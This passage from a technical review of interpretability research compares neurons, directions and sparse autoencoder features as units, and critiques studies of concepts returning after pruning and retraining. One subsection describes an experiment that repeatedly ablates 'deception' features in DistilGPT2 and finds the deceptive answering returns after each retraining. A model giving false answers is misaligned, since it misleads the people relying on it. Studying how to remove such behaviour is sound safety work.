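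However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If the example had no colours, it would have two concepts and two neurons, so each concept could have its own neuron, but both neurons would still respond to both concepts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways, besides superposition, that neurons can become polysemantic.

### Ranges of activation

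Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, keep the neuron as the unit but divide up its values. Their method, NeuronLens, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a residual-stream dimension on texts about a concept, and assigns the concept the range from

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.

To erase the concept, they set the dimension to zero only when its activation falls within that range. They compared this with zeroing the same dimensions on every input, using models that sort texts by topic. They intervened on the top 50% of dimensions in GPT-2's penultimate layer and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B's. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

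| Model and dataset | Target topic, always zeroed | Target topic, range only | Other topics, always zeroed | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking erased the target almost as well and did less damage to other topics, though in Llama the damage was still severe. It also did less harm to ordinary text prediction. Llama's perplexity (higher means worse prediction) rose from 7.0 to 7.9 with the DBPedia ranges, and to 12.2 when the dimensions were always set to zero.

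The ranges are less exclusive than the name suggests. For A3, the best of the six neurons in the running example, the range is 0.4 to 1.4, which includes about 99% of concept tokens but also 31% of other tokens. B2's range includes 69% of other tokens. Some of the benefit may therefore come from intervening less often. Zeroing the same dimensions on an equal number of randomly chosen inputs would show how much.

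Ranges also cannot separate concepts that produce the same activation, such as place names and months in neuron 1 of the two-neuron example. Haider and colleagues themselves show a polysemantic neuron whose activations for different concepts overlap completely.

### Neurons that work together

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looks for groups of MLP neurons without choosing concepts in advance. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if the pair appeared in these lists together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then divided the resulting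 graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

They tested the communities on new prompts by setting neurons' activations at the last token to zero. A few "always on" neurons, which matter for many prompts, stayed active in every test. Removing a community had to change the model's next-token probabilities substantially, while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave them nearly unchanged. Removing both together also had to have a large effect, since otherwise those layers would not matter for the prompt.

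One community of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing these neurons changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Keeping only these six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, changed the predictions by a median of 0.053.

Testing the six neurons one at a time would have missed this. With the rest of the six layers switched off, removing any one of the neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing a particular three raised it to 2.20. The researchers call this redundant voting. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

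The researchers also compared eight scores for choosing the neurons, in a smaller run with one million prompts. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one community passed all the tests:

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
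| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the writing vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Scores without gradients did no better than a baseline that shuffled neurons between communities. This baseline is hard to beat because it takes its neurons from successful communities found with the best score and changes only how they are grouped. The test also favours scores that use gradients, because gradients estimate the effect of the ablation that decides whether a community passes. None of the eight scores contrasts a concept with a comparison set, so the result does not show that differences of means would fail.

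In the main run, communities explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups or on groups that the method missed, for instance because it examines only the last token. Most communities also correspond to small operations rather than concepts in the usual sense. A language model classified 42.3% of communities as completing common phrases and only 9.0% as promoting the vocabulary of a topic such as football.

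### Directions across a layer

In their audit of 17 models, Wu and colleagues also compared single neurons with directions. They clamped the most selective neurons, holding each activation at a chosen value. These neurons had been less selective on new data, and clamping them made the text worse without introducing the concept. Adding a direction to the residual stream did introduce it, as in the story steered towards Paris.

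Clamping an MLP neuron and steering both push the residual stream along a direction. The clamped neuron pushes along its writing vector, which training fixed and which need not point towards the concept, whereas the researchers built the steering direction from examples of the concept and tuned its layer and strength. The comparison shows that a selective neuron is often a poor means of controlling the model, although activating the Obama neuron did help Qwen2.5-7B recall facts about him.

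Directions seem to represent some information particularly well. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities. In all 17 models, the probes explained roughly 43% to 68% of the variation in the coordinates of cities left out of training, and almost none after the researchers shuffled the labels. This shows the models encode geography, but the experiment did not test whether they use these directions.

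Directions also did best in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a causal comparison of methods for finding the variables that a model computes with. The top method, distributed alignment search, uses labelled examples to learn directions along which swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as the variable predicts. Its lead is partly to be expected, because it trains on the kind of effect that the benchmark measures. A good intervention also doesn't guarantee that the site is special, as the optimised edits of random attention heads showed. Straight directions may not be the best choice either, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods.

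### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Steering and alignment search need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions in unlabelled activations. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder E turns h into a longer list z of feature activations, and f sets most of them to zero. The decoder D then rebuilds h from the few features that remain, each of which has its own direction in D. The vectors b and c are constants that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

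‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z),

where the penalty discourages many or large feature activations. The TopK version has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

In the two-neuron example, an encoder with the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) turns the place-name vector (3, 3) into (6, 0, −6). Replacing the negative value with zero gives z = (6, 0, 0). With a decoder direction of (0.5, 0.5) for the first feature, the output is the original vector, (3, 3). Months activate only the second feature and colours only the third, so each concept that was mixed across the two neurons now has its own feature.

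### Do the features separate concepts better?

Early evidence favoured the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. On manual inspection, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

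In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with residual-stream dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. Their separability score is 0 if a unit has the same distribution of activations for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For 14 topics, the average score was 0.405 for residual-stream dimensions, 0.621 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. But the score favours sparse features, because a unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept, so a feature active on only one text would get the maximum.

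Fereidouni and colleagues' erasure experiments avoid this problem. They measured how much more an intervention hurt the target concept than the others. When the researchers damped each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, features did better than the model's own dimensions in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they zeroed whole units, the crudest kind of ablation, features had no general advantage, doing better in only 19 of 40.

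Other tests are less favourable. Mueller and colleagues found that features were no better than the model's original dimensions for locating causal variables. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced parts of the autoencoders with random values:

| Test | Trained autoencoders | Partly random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
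| Probing with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also generated artificial data from known features. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A good reconstruction and a plausible explanation are therefore weak evidence that a feature is a unit of the model.

### Same data, different features

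A map built from features should also stay much the same when the autoencoder is retrained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

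In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%.

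The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. With the older design, which penalises the sum of the activations, 0.3% of features were unstable at a similar level of sparsity. But that design explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also responded more often to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, though, the unstable features of different runs occupied similar low-dimensional regions of activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the same region along different axes. In artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, those 20 were hard to recover individually,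 while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. For such concepts, the plane may be a more reproducible unit than any direction within it.

By measuring stability, the researchers also found a failure that was not evident from explanation scores. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

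### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid many of these problems because they are fixed parts of the model. Everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B gets the same neuron 11,888 in layer 14, with no auxiliary network to train and no reconstruction error to account for.

Neurons may also be better units than earlier comparisons suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that researchers had compared learned features with the output of the MLP block, whose coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for the units that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used MLP neurons instead of the block's output. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb form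 almost perfectly, and the neurons matched autoencoder features in sparsity.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple and frequent task, so it may be unusually well suited to neurons. But Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state when the model must name the state's capital. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer. Neurons and learned features may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP block with sparse features, describes many of the learned features as "neurons in disguise".

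### What "where" means for each unit

A statement such as "place names are in layer 12" refers to something different for each unit:

| Unit | What its location consists of |
|---|---|
| MLP neuron | A numbered hidden unit in one layer |
| Activation range | A neuron and two limits, so the same neuron can be the location of several concepts |
| Community | A list of neurons, often in several layers |
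| Direction | A layer and a weight for every dimension of the residual stream there |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A layer and a direction in one particular trained autoencoder |

A direction can be assigned to a layer but not to a single neuron. That layer is often only where researchers read or added the direction, because the residual stream carries it on to later layers. A community is a specific set of neurons, often spread across several layers. Listing the "an" community under its average layer would hide that it spans layers 2 to 14. Feature numbers apply only within one autoencoder, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in another.

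The units also differ in what one can remove. Deleting an MLP neuron's reading and writing vectors removes the neuron and makes the model smaller. A whole community of neurons can be deleted the same way. Removing a direction requires changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but it removes no neurons. Deleting a feature from an autoencoder leaves the model unchanged, and if the model is later compressed, the autoencoder may no longer fit it.

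## Where does a concept go when its neurons are pruned and the model is retrained?

Unlike ablation, pruning permanently sets a neuron's weights to zero, and researchers can then retrain the rest of the model. Retraining can rebuild a lost ability in other neurons, whereas self-repair can only use what the model already contains. In the best-known test of this, Lo and colleagues (2024) concluded that models quickly relearn a concept after losing the neurons that encode it most strongly. They also concluded that the concept moves from later layers to earlier ones, but their figures support this less well.

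### Half of the neurons removed

The experiment used GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and two smaller models with six layers each, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2. The neurons are residual-stream dimensions. Each layer has 768 of them, and the embedding layer counts as layer 0, so the six-layer models have 7 × 768 = 5,376 neurons. For each model, the researchers went through four steps:

1. They trained it for three epochs (passes through the training data) to find names in news articles and label them as persons, locations, organisations or miscellaneous.
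2. They ranked all neurons by their concept saliency for location names, in blocks of 100.
3. They pruned the top half of the ranking.
4. They retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs and ranked the neurons again every two epochs.

They report that ranking the neurons with a linear probe instead changed the results by less than 1%. As a baseline, they also pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons. The table gives F1-scores for all four kinds of name, averaged over three runs:

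| | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to label names after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The pattern was similar for locations alone, where one run fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941. It was also similar when the researchers pruned the neurons for person names instead.

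After losing half its neurons, DistilBERT became nearly useless for every kind of name, not just for locations. Lo and colleagues take this collapse as confirmation that they removed neurons the model needs for the task, but removing any other half might have had the same effect, and they report no random baseline for this model.

In DistilGPT2, where Lo and colleagues do report a random-pruning baseline, random pruning halved the score, while pruning the location neurons lowered it by only a ninth. If the location neurons were especially important, one would expect the opposite. Lo and colleagues say this fits their expectations because random neurons probably do not capture coherent concepts that the task requires, but that would be a reason for random pruning to do less harm.

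The embedding layer may explain the difference. At most 1% of DistilGPT2's highest-ranking location neurons were in layer 0, so pruning them removed no more than about 27 of that layer's 768 neurons. Random pruning removed about 384 from that layer, and every later layer builds on its output. DistilBERT had about 12% of its top location neurons in layer 0, or roughly 330 neurons, which could be one reason it collapsed and DistilGPT2 did not. A baseline that removes equally many random neurons from each layer would test this.

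The retrained DistilGPT2 also scored higher than before pruning, 0.507 against 0.434, because it had trained for eight epochs on top of the original three. An intact model trained for eight extra epochs would be a better baseline for judging whether the pruned one has fully recovered.

The concept returned during retraining that explicitly taught the model to recognise place names again, with 7,140 labelled locations in each epoch. The result matters for anyone who prunes a model and then lets others fine-tune it on data that contain the concept, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen during training on unrelated text.

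### Two tables that disagree

Lo and colleagues count a neuron as salient if its concept saliency is above 0.5. They found that DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons salient for locations before pruning, but layer 4 did after retraining. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while GPT-2's salient neurons ended up spread more evenly. Lo and colleagues conclude that concepts from later layers return in earlier ones.

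The evidence from DistilGPT2 is doubtful, however. The preprint has one table for the pruning of location neurons and another for random pruning. Both start from the same kind of model, so the two columns for the intact model should be almost the same:

| Layer | Location neurons pruned: before | Location neurons pruned: after retraining | Random neurons pruned: before | Random neurons pruned: after retraining |
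|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 13.7% | 19.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 20.7% | 21.0% | 15.3% |
| 6 | 25.8% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 28.3% |

The intact model's profile differs between the two tables. Layer 6 has 25.8% of the salient neurons in one and 7.0% in the other. But the intact model's profile in the random-pruning table is within 0.8 percentage points of the *retrained* model's profile in the location-pruning table in every layer. The most likely explanation is that the two columns in the location-pruning table are swapped.

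The exact percentages support the same conclusion. Each corresponds to a whole number of neurons out of either 2,700 or 1,300. For example, 7.778% is 210 of 2,700, and 25.846% is 336 of 1,300. Half of the intact model's neurons, rounded to blocks of 100, is 2,700, and half of those that survive pruning is about 1,300. In the random-pruning table, the intact model's column adds up to 2,700 neurons and the retrained model's to 1,300. The table for GPT-2 has the same pattern, with 4,600 before pruning and 2,300 after. Only the table for DistilGPT2's location neurons has the smaller number before pruning and the larger one after.

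If the columns are indeed swapped, the last layer's share rose from 7.8% to 25.8%, so place names moved towards the end of DistilGPT2 rather than its middle. They also moved that way after random pruning. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the highest of any layer, while the shares of the four layers before it fell from 10% or 11% each to less than 8%. Apart from slight gains in layers 1 to 4 of GPT-2, the evidence for a move to earlier layers would come from DistilBERT alone.

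### How pruning changes a ranking without any relearning

DistilBERT's layer profile would have changed even if its neurons had learned nothing during retraining. Concept saliency depends only on a neuron's rank, so removing the top neurons raises the rank of all the others.

The six-neuron example shows the effect on a small scale. Ranked by raw difference of means, the neurons are B1, B2, A3, B3, A1, A2. The top half is B1, B2 and A3, so layer A has one third of it. If we prune these three neurons and give them a score of zero, the top half becomes B3, A1 and A2. Layer A's share doubles to two thirds, although no surviving neuron has changed how it responds.

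The same calculation works for a whole model. Suppose it has L layers of equal size, and a layer has a share s of the neurons in the top half of the ranking. Measured as a fraction of half the model, the layer has 2/L neurons in total and loses s of them. If the pruned neurons go to the bottom of the ranking, the survivors make up the new top half, so

new share = 2/L − s.

A layer with an average share, 1/L, keeps it. A layer above the average falls below it by the same amount, and the other way round. Lo and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their figures for DistilBERT, where L is 7, allow a comparison:

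| Layer | Reported before pruning | Expected without relearning | Reported after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The steep fall in layer 6 and the gains in layers 1 to 4 can therefore be explained without relearning. The formula wrongly predicts a gain for layer 0, which lost share, and its figures for layers 4 and 5 are too low.

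It depends on two assumptions. The first is that each column lists how the model's salient neurons are divided among the layers. The columns do add up to 100, but Lo and colleagues describe the figures as normalised by the number of unpruned neurons in each layer, which could mean they are rates per surviving neuron. In that case the formula does not apply, and layer 6 did become one of the layers where place names are weakest. But that reading is hard to reconcile with their statement that the most salient neurons after retraining are still in layers 5 and 6.

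The other assumption is that pruned neurons stay in the ranking, at the bottom. Since half of all neurons were pruned, every survivor would then get a saliency above 0.5, whatever it responds to. The table couldn't show relearning, and its last two columns would be identical. The columns differ, so the researchers probably didn't rank neurons this way. The counts of 1,300 and 2,300 suggest that they ranked the survivors only among themselves, at least for the GPT models.

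If they did the same for DistilBERT, the table means something different. The column of expected values would give each layer's share of all surviving neurons, and the last column its share of the top half of the survivors. Dividing the last column by the expected values and halving the result then gives the fraction of a layer's survivors that are salient. For layer 5, this is half of 16.0/9.6, or 84%. It is 67% for layer 4, 69% for layer 6 and between 28% and 47% for layers 0 to 3. Before pruning, the salient fraction was 47% in layer 4, 67% in layer 5, 77% in layer 6 and 36% to 43% in the lower layers.

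On this reading, place names remained strongest in the last three layers, with some shift from layer 6 to layers 4 and 5. The lower layers' share rose mainly because the upper layers had lost more neurons. Training a probe on each layer before pruning and after retraining would avoid this problem, because one layer's accuracy can rise without another's falling.

Rank-based scores also make it hard to tell how much of a concept has returned. In another experiment on DistilBERT, Lo and colleagues pruned the top half of the neurons for the USA, Mexico and Canada and checked whether the model had relearned the broader concept of North America. Most layers ended with an average saliency of 0.45 to 0.65, which they describe as a modest recovery. But because saliency is based on ranks, it averages about 0.5 over a model for any concept, even a meaningless one.

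### Primed neurons

Lo and colleagues suggest that a concept returns in certain neurons because they were "primed" for it, meaning they already responded to something similar. To test this, they introduced a second score, concept similarity, which compares the five tokens that activate a neuron most before pruning with the five that activate it most after retraining. The score is high if the two sets have similar meanings.

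In DistilBERT, neurons that were highly salient for locations after retraining also tended to have high concept similarity, meaning that their top tokens were similar to their old ones. A neuron with both properties must have responded to something like place names before. The researchers warn against drawing a firm link between the two measures, because most neurons scored above 0.5 on both and varied widely within that range.

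There is also a simpler explanation for the pattern. The pruning removed only the top half of the ranking, so some neurons just below the cutoff presumably already responded to place names. A neuron that still does after retraining scores highly on both measures without having relearned the concept.

When the researchers pruned the neurons for names of persons, the pattern across layers was the opposite of what we would expect from priming. After eight epochs, layers 5 and 6 had the highest average saliency, at 0.80 and 0.87, but the lowest average similarity, at 0.11 and 0.04. Similarity was highest in layer 0, at 0.93. So the layers that responded most strongly to names of persons were the ones whose top tokens had changed the most.

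Individual neurons do not fit a single account either. Lo and colleagues list the five neurons most salient for locations after two epochs of retraining. None of the five kept any of its old top tokens. One had responded most strongly to surnames such as Wilcox, Navarro and Peterson, and now responded to Congo, Delhi and Hague. Surnames and place names are both names, so one could still call this neuron primed. Another went from "106", "Homer", "39", "Says" and "57" to parts of place names such as "Aires" and "Lumpur", which have no obvious connection to the old tokens. Judging by the neurons' index numbers, four of the five are in the last layer and one is in layer 5, so the strongest relearning was not in the early or middle layers.

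These examples also matter for the claim that retraining makes neurons polysemantic, so that they respond to both the old and the new concept. The main example is a neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT. Its top tokens were originally "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron seems to have kept some old tokens and added new ones, but the new ones are adjectives of nationality or region, which the training data label as miscellaneous names, not locations. It may have learned to recognise a different kind of name from the one the researchers had pruned.

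The top five tokens are also a narrow basis for calling a neuron polysemantic, because the neuron could have responded to places all along with activations too low to make the list. In the abstract of the conference version, published later in 2024, Lo and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They write that the findings "suggest" rather than "demonstrate" that neurons can blend old and new concepts, and they specify that the retraining was for named entity recognition.

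### Was the concept ever gone?

Removing the neurons that best encode a concept may not remove the concept. In Dalvi and colleagues' translation model, a probe could still label most parts of speech from the lowest-ranked neurons. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that a large enough random subset of a layer's neurons closely resembles the whole layer. The neurons kept in the pruning experiment are not a random subset, because the highest-scoring ones were removed, but they are half of the model.

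If the remaining neurons still encoded place names after pruning, retraining only had to reconnect them to the output, which would explain why two epochs were enough. Researchers could check this by training a probe for place names on the pruned model before any retraining. They could also freeze the pruned network and retrain only the classifier that turns its activations into labels. If performance recovered fully, that would mean the pruned network still encoded place names but could no longer use them to produce labels.

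Training can also change how a concept's neurons are distributed across layers without any pruning. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks concept-specific neurons as a language model trains. In the untrained model, they were most common in the first layer, where random weights can only pick up overlaps between words. After 100,000 training steps, the distribution had changed, with many of these neurons in the first layers and a low point at layer 10.

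The profile hardly changed after that, so further training does not always move concepts. But switching from general text to labelling names is a larger change than continuing the same training. Attributing a shift to pruning would require retraining an intact model for the same eight epochs and comparing the two profiles. The closest to such a control is the random baseline in DistilGPT2, where the last layer's share of salient neurons quadrupled although the pruning had not targeted place names.

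### Ten rounds of removal

If a concept returns after one round of pruning, one could remove it again. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) did this ten times with deception in DistilGPT2, defined narrowly as giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one. In each cycle, Kapelko ranked sparse autoencoder features from the MLP blocks of layers 2 and 3 by a deception score, removed up to 50 of the top ones, and then trained the model for five epochs on 1,000 false statements.

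The deception score fell sharply after each removal but returned to its old level or higher after each round of training. It had not declined by the end of the tenth cycle. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed across the network and that the features involved also serve other purposes.

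The design leaves room for other explanations. The score for a feature is

highest activation on any false statement / average activation on true statements.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 1% of true inputs and 1% of false inputs, and 0 on the rest. Its score is 1/0.01 = 100, even though it is equally active on both kinds of input. A similar feature that is active on half of all inputs scores only 2. The ranking therefore favours rarely active features. If the score returns after training, the model has not necessarily rebuilt a mechanism for deception.

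The training, rather than the removals, probably caused the damage to ordinary text. Most of the increase in perplexity came during the training phases, and over ten cycles the model went through the same 1,000 false statements 50 times. A model trained the same way without ablation might have deteriorated just as much. Kapelko acknowledges that runs with random features would strengthen the evidence.

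In a failed first attempt, Kapelko blocked the same features in every cycle, and perplexity rose to 120 after the first round of training. Kapelko's explanation is that training had changed the model's activations so much that the autoencoder's features no longer matched them. This makes it hard to use those features to track a concept through retraining.

### A mechanism that returned to the same place

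Pruned neurons cannot relearn, so in Lo and colleagues' experiment the concept had to return somewhere else. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) examines what happens when training damages an ability but leaves every part of the network in place. It studies attention heads in GPT-2 small rather than neurons. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once.

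Earlier research had identified the heads that do this. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and other heads keep them from copying the repeated one. Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on wrong versions of the sentences. In one version, the final name was the repeated one, "Mark". The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference of logits, fell from 3.55 to −11.06 within five epochs. The heads that had promoted the right name now promoted the wrong one.

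They then retrained the model on correct sentences and searched again for the heads responsible. The model recovered its performance, using nearly the same heads in their original roles. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, copied the right name even more strongly than before the corruption. They found a similar return to the original mechanism in a second task, producing a number greater than a given one.

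The model may have had little to rebuild during retraining. After three epochs of a milder corruption, in which the sentences ended with a random name, it still ranked the right name first for an example prompt. The logits were 21.70 for "Mary" and 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which makes "Mary" only about 1.35 times as likely. Some of the old mechanism had evidently survived, and strengthening it presumably takes smaller changes to the weights than building a new one elsewhere.

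The study also trained the undamaged model further on the correct sentences, a control that the pruning experiment lacks. Three epochs of this training raised the preference for the right name from 3.55 to 11.56. Part of the increase came from additional heads contributing to the task. Head 10 in layer 10, which had mainly been a backup for the name movers, became a name mover itself, and its contribution to the output rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Further training alone can therefore spread a function to new parts of a model. If a pruned and retrained model uses new neurons for a concept, that does not by itself show that they are replacing the lost ones.

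### Traces of a forgotten language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in speech recognition. Children adopted from abroad often forget their first language completely, yet relearn its sounds faster than people who never knew it. To test whether this requires something special about young brains, the researchers trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. The models had 12 encoder layers, which process the sound, and six decoder layers, which produce the text.

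In one example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. Within 4,000 updates on French, its German accuracy fell to 25.9%, about what the original German decoder achieves on randomly shuffled sound (25.4%). Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, about the same as that of a model that had never learned German (93.7%).

To look for traces of German, the researchers played 500 German recordings to several models. For each layer of a model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of recordings, and compared these similarities between models. The model that had switched to French was still more similar to a German model than a purely French model was. Averaged over several pairs of languages, this trace was almost entirely in encoder layers 1 to 4 and close to zero in layers 5 to 12. Unlike ranks, this comparison treats each layer separately,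 so a loss in one layer cannot produce a trace in another.

Part of the trace was not specific to German. A model that had switched from English to French also resembled the German model more than a purely French one did, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The early layers may have kept the many features of pronunciation that English and German share.

The researchers distinguished between the two possibilities by training the models on German again. The model with early exposure to German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the purely French model, and in 12.8% fewer than the model that had started with English. They then swapped blocks of layers between the model with early exposure and the purely French one. The advantage shrank most when they swapped layers 1 to 4, so the traces of German in these layers contribute to faster relearning.

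The early layers of the speech models had processed German sounds from the beginning, and French training changed these layers less than the rest. The result resembles the claim that pruned concepts return in earlier layers, but German had not moved there. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that changing the early layers would disrupt a great deal because later layers depend on them, while later layers are easier to overwrite.

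The comparison with models that never knew the language also clarifies what "relearning" means, because it shows how much faster a model learns something the second time. Lo and colleagues have no such comparison for place names, but their figures allow a rough one. The original DistilBERT needed three epochs of training to reach an F1-score of 0.937 on names. After losing half of its neurons, it reached only 0.928 after eight epochs. The pruned model had fewer neurons, so the two are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that it learned the task faster the second time.

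## What happens to concepts when a model is compressed or loses layers?

Many people run language models in a compressed form, with some weights set to zero, weights stored at lower precision, or whole layers removed. A model can rebuild a lost concept in other neurons only if it is retrained, but compression alone may make a concept harder to read from the activations, shift it to a different direction in activation space, or remove its influence on the output. A map of where concepts are located in the original model may therefore be wrong for the compressed copy that people use.

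### Removing and rounding weights

The pruning methods in this section remove individual weights, whereas Lo and colleagues removed whole neurons. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero by setting them to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation the weight acts on, and removes the weights with the smallest products.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.3 on an input that is typically around 10, and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is typically around 0.2. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 weight first, which changes the neuron's total input by about 3. Wanda removes the 0.5 weight first, which changes the total by about 0.1.

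Rounding, or quantization, keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. In the simplest version, the largest weight in each row of a matrix sets the step size, and the other weights in that row move to the nearest step. If the largest weight is 0.7, a 4-bit format has steps of 0.1, so 0.34 becomes 0.3 and 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.0055, and the same weights become 0.342 and 0.039.

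### Which features survive pruning?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three small language models, removing up to 60% of their weights. They trained new sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of each original and pruned model. They counted a feature from the original model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

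| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% | over 1,000,000 | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 2,583 | 53 |

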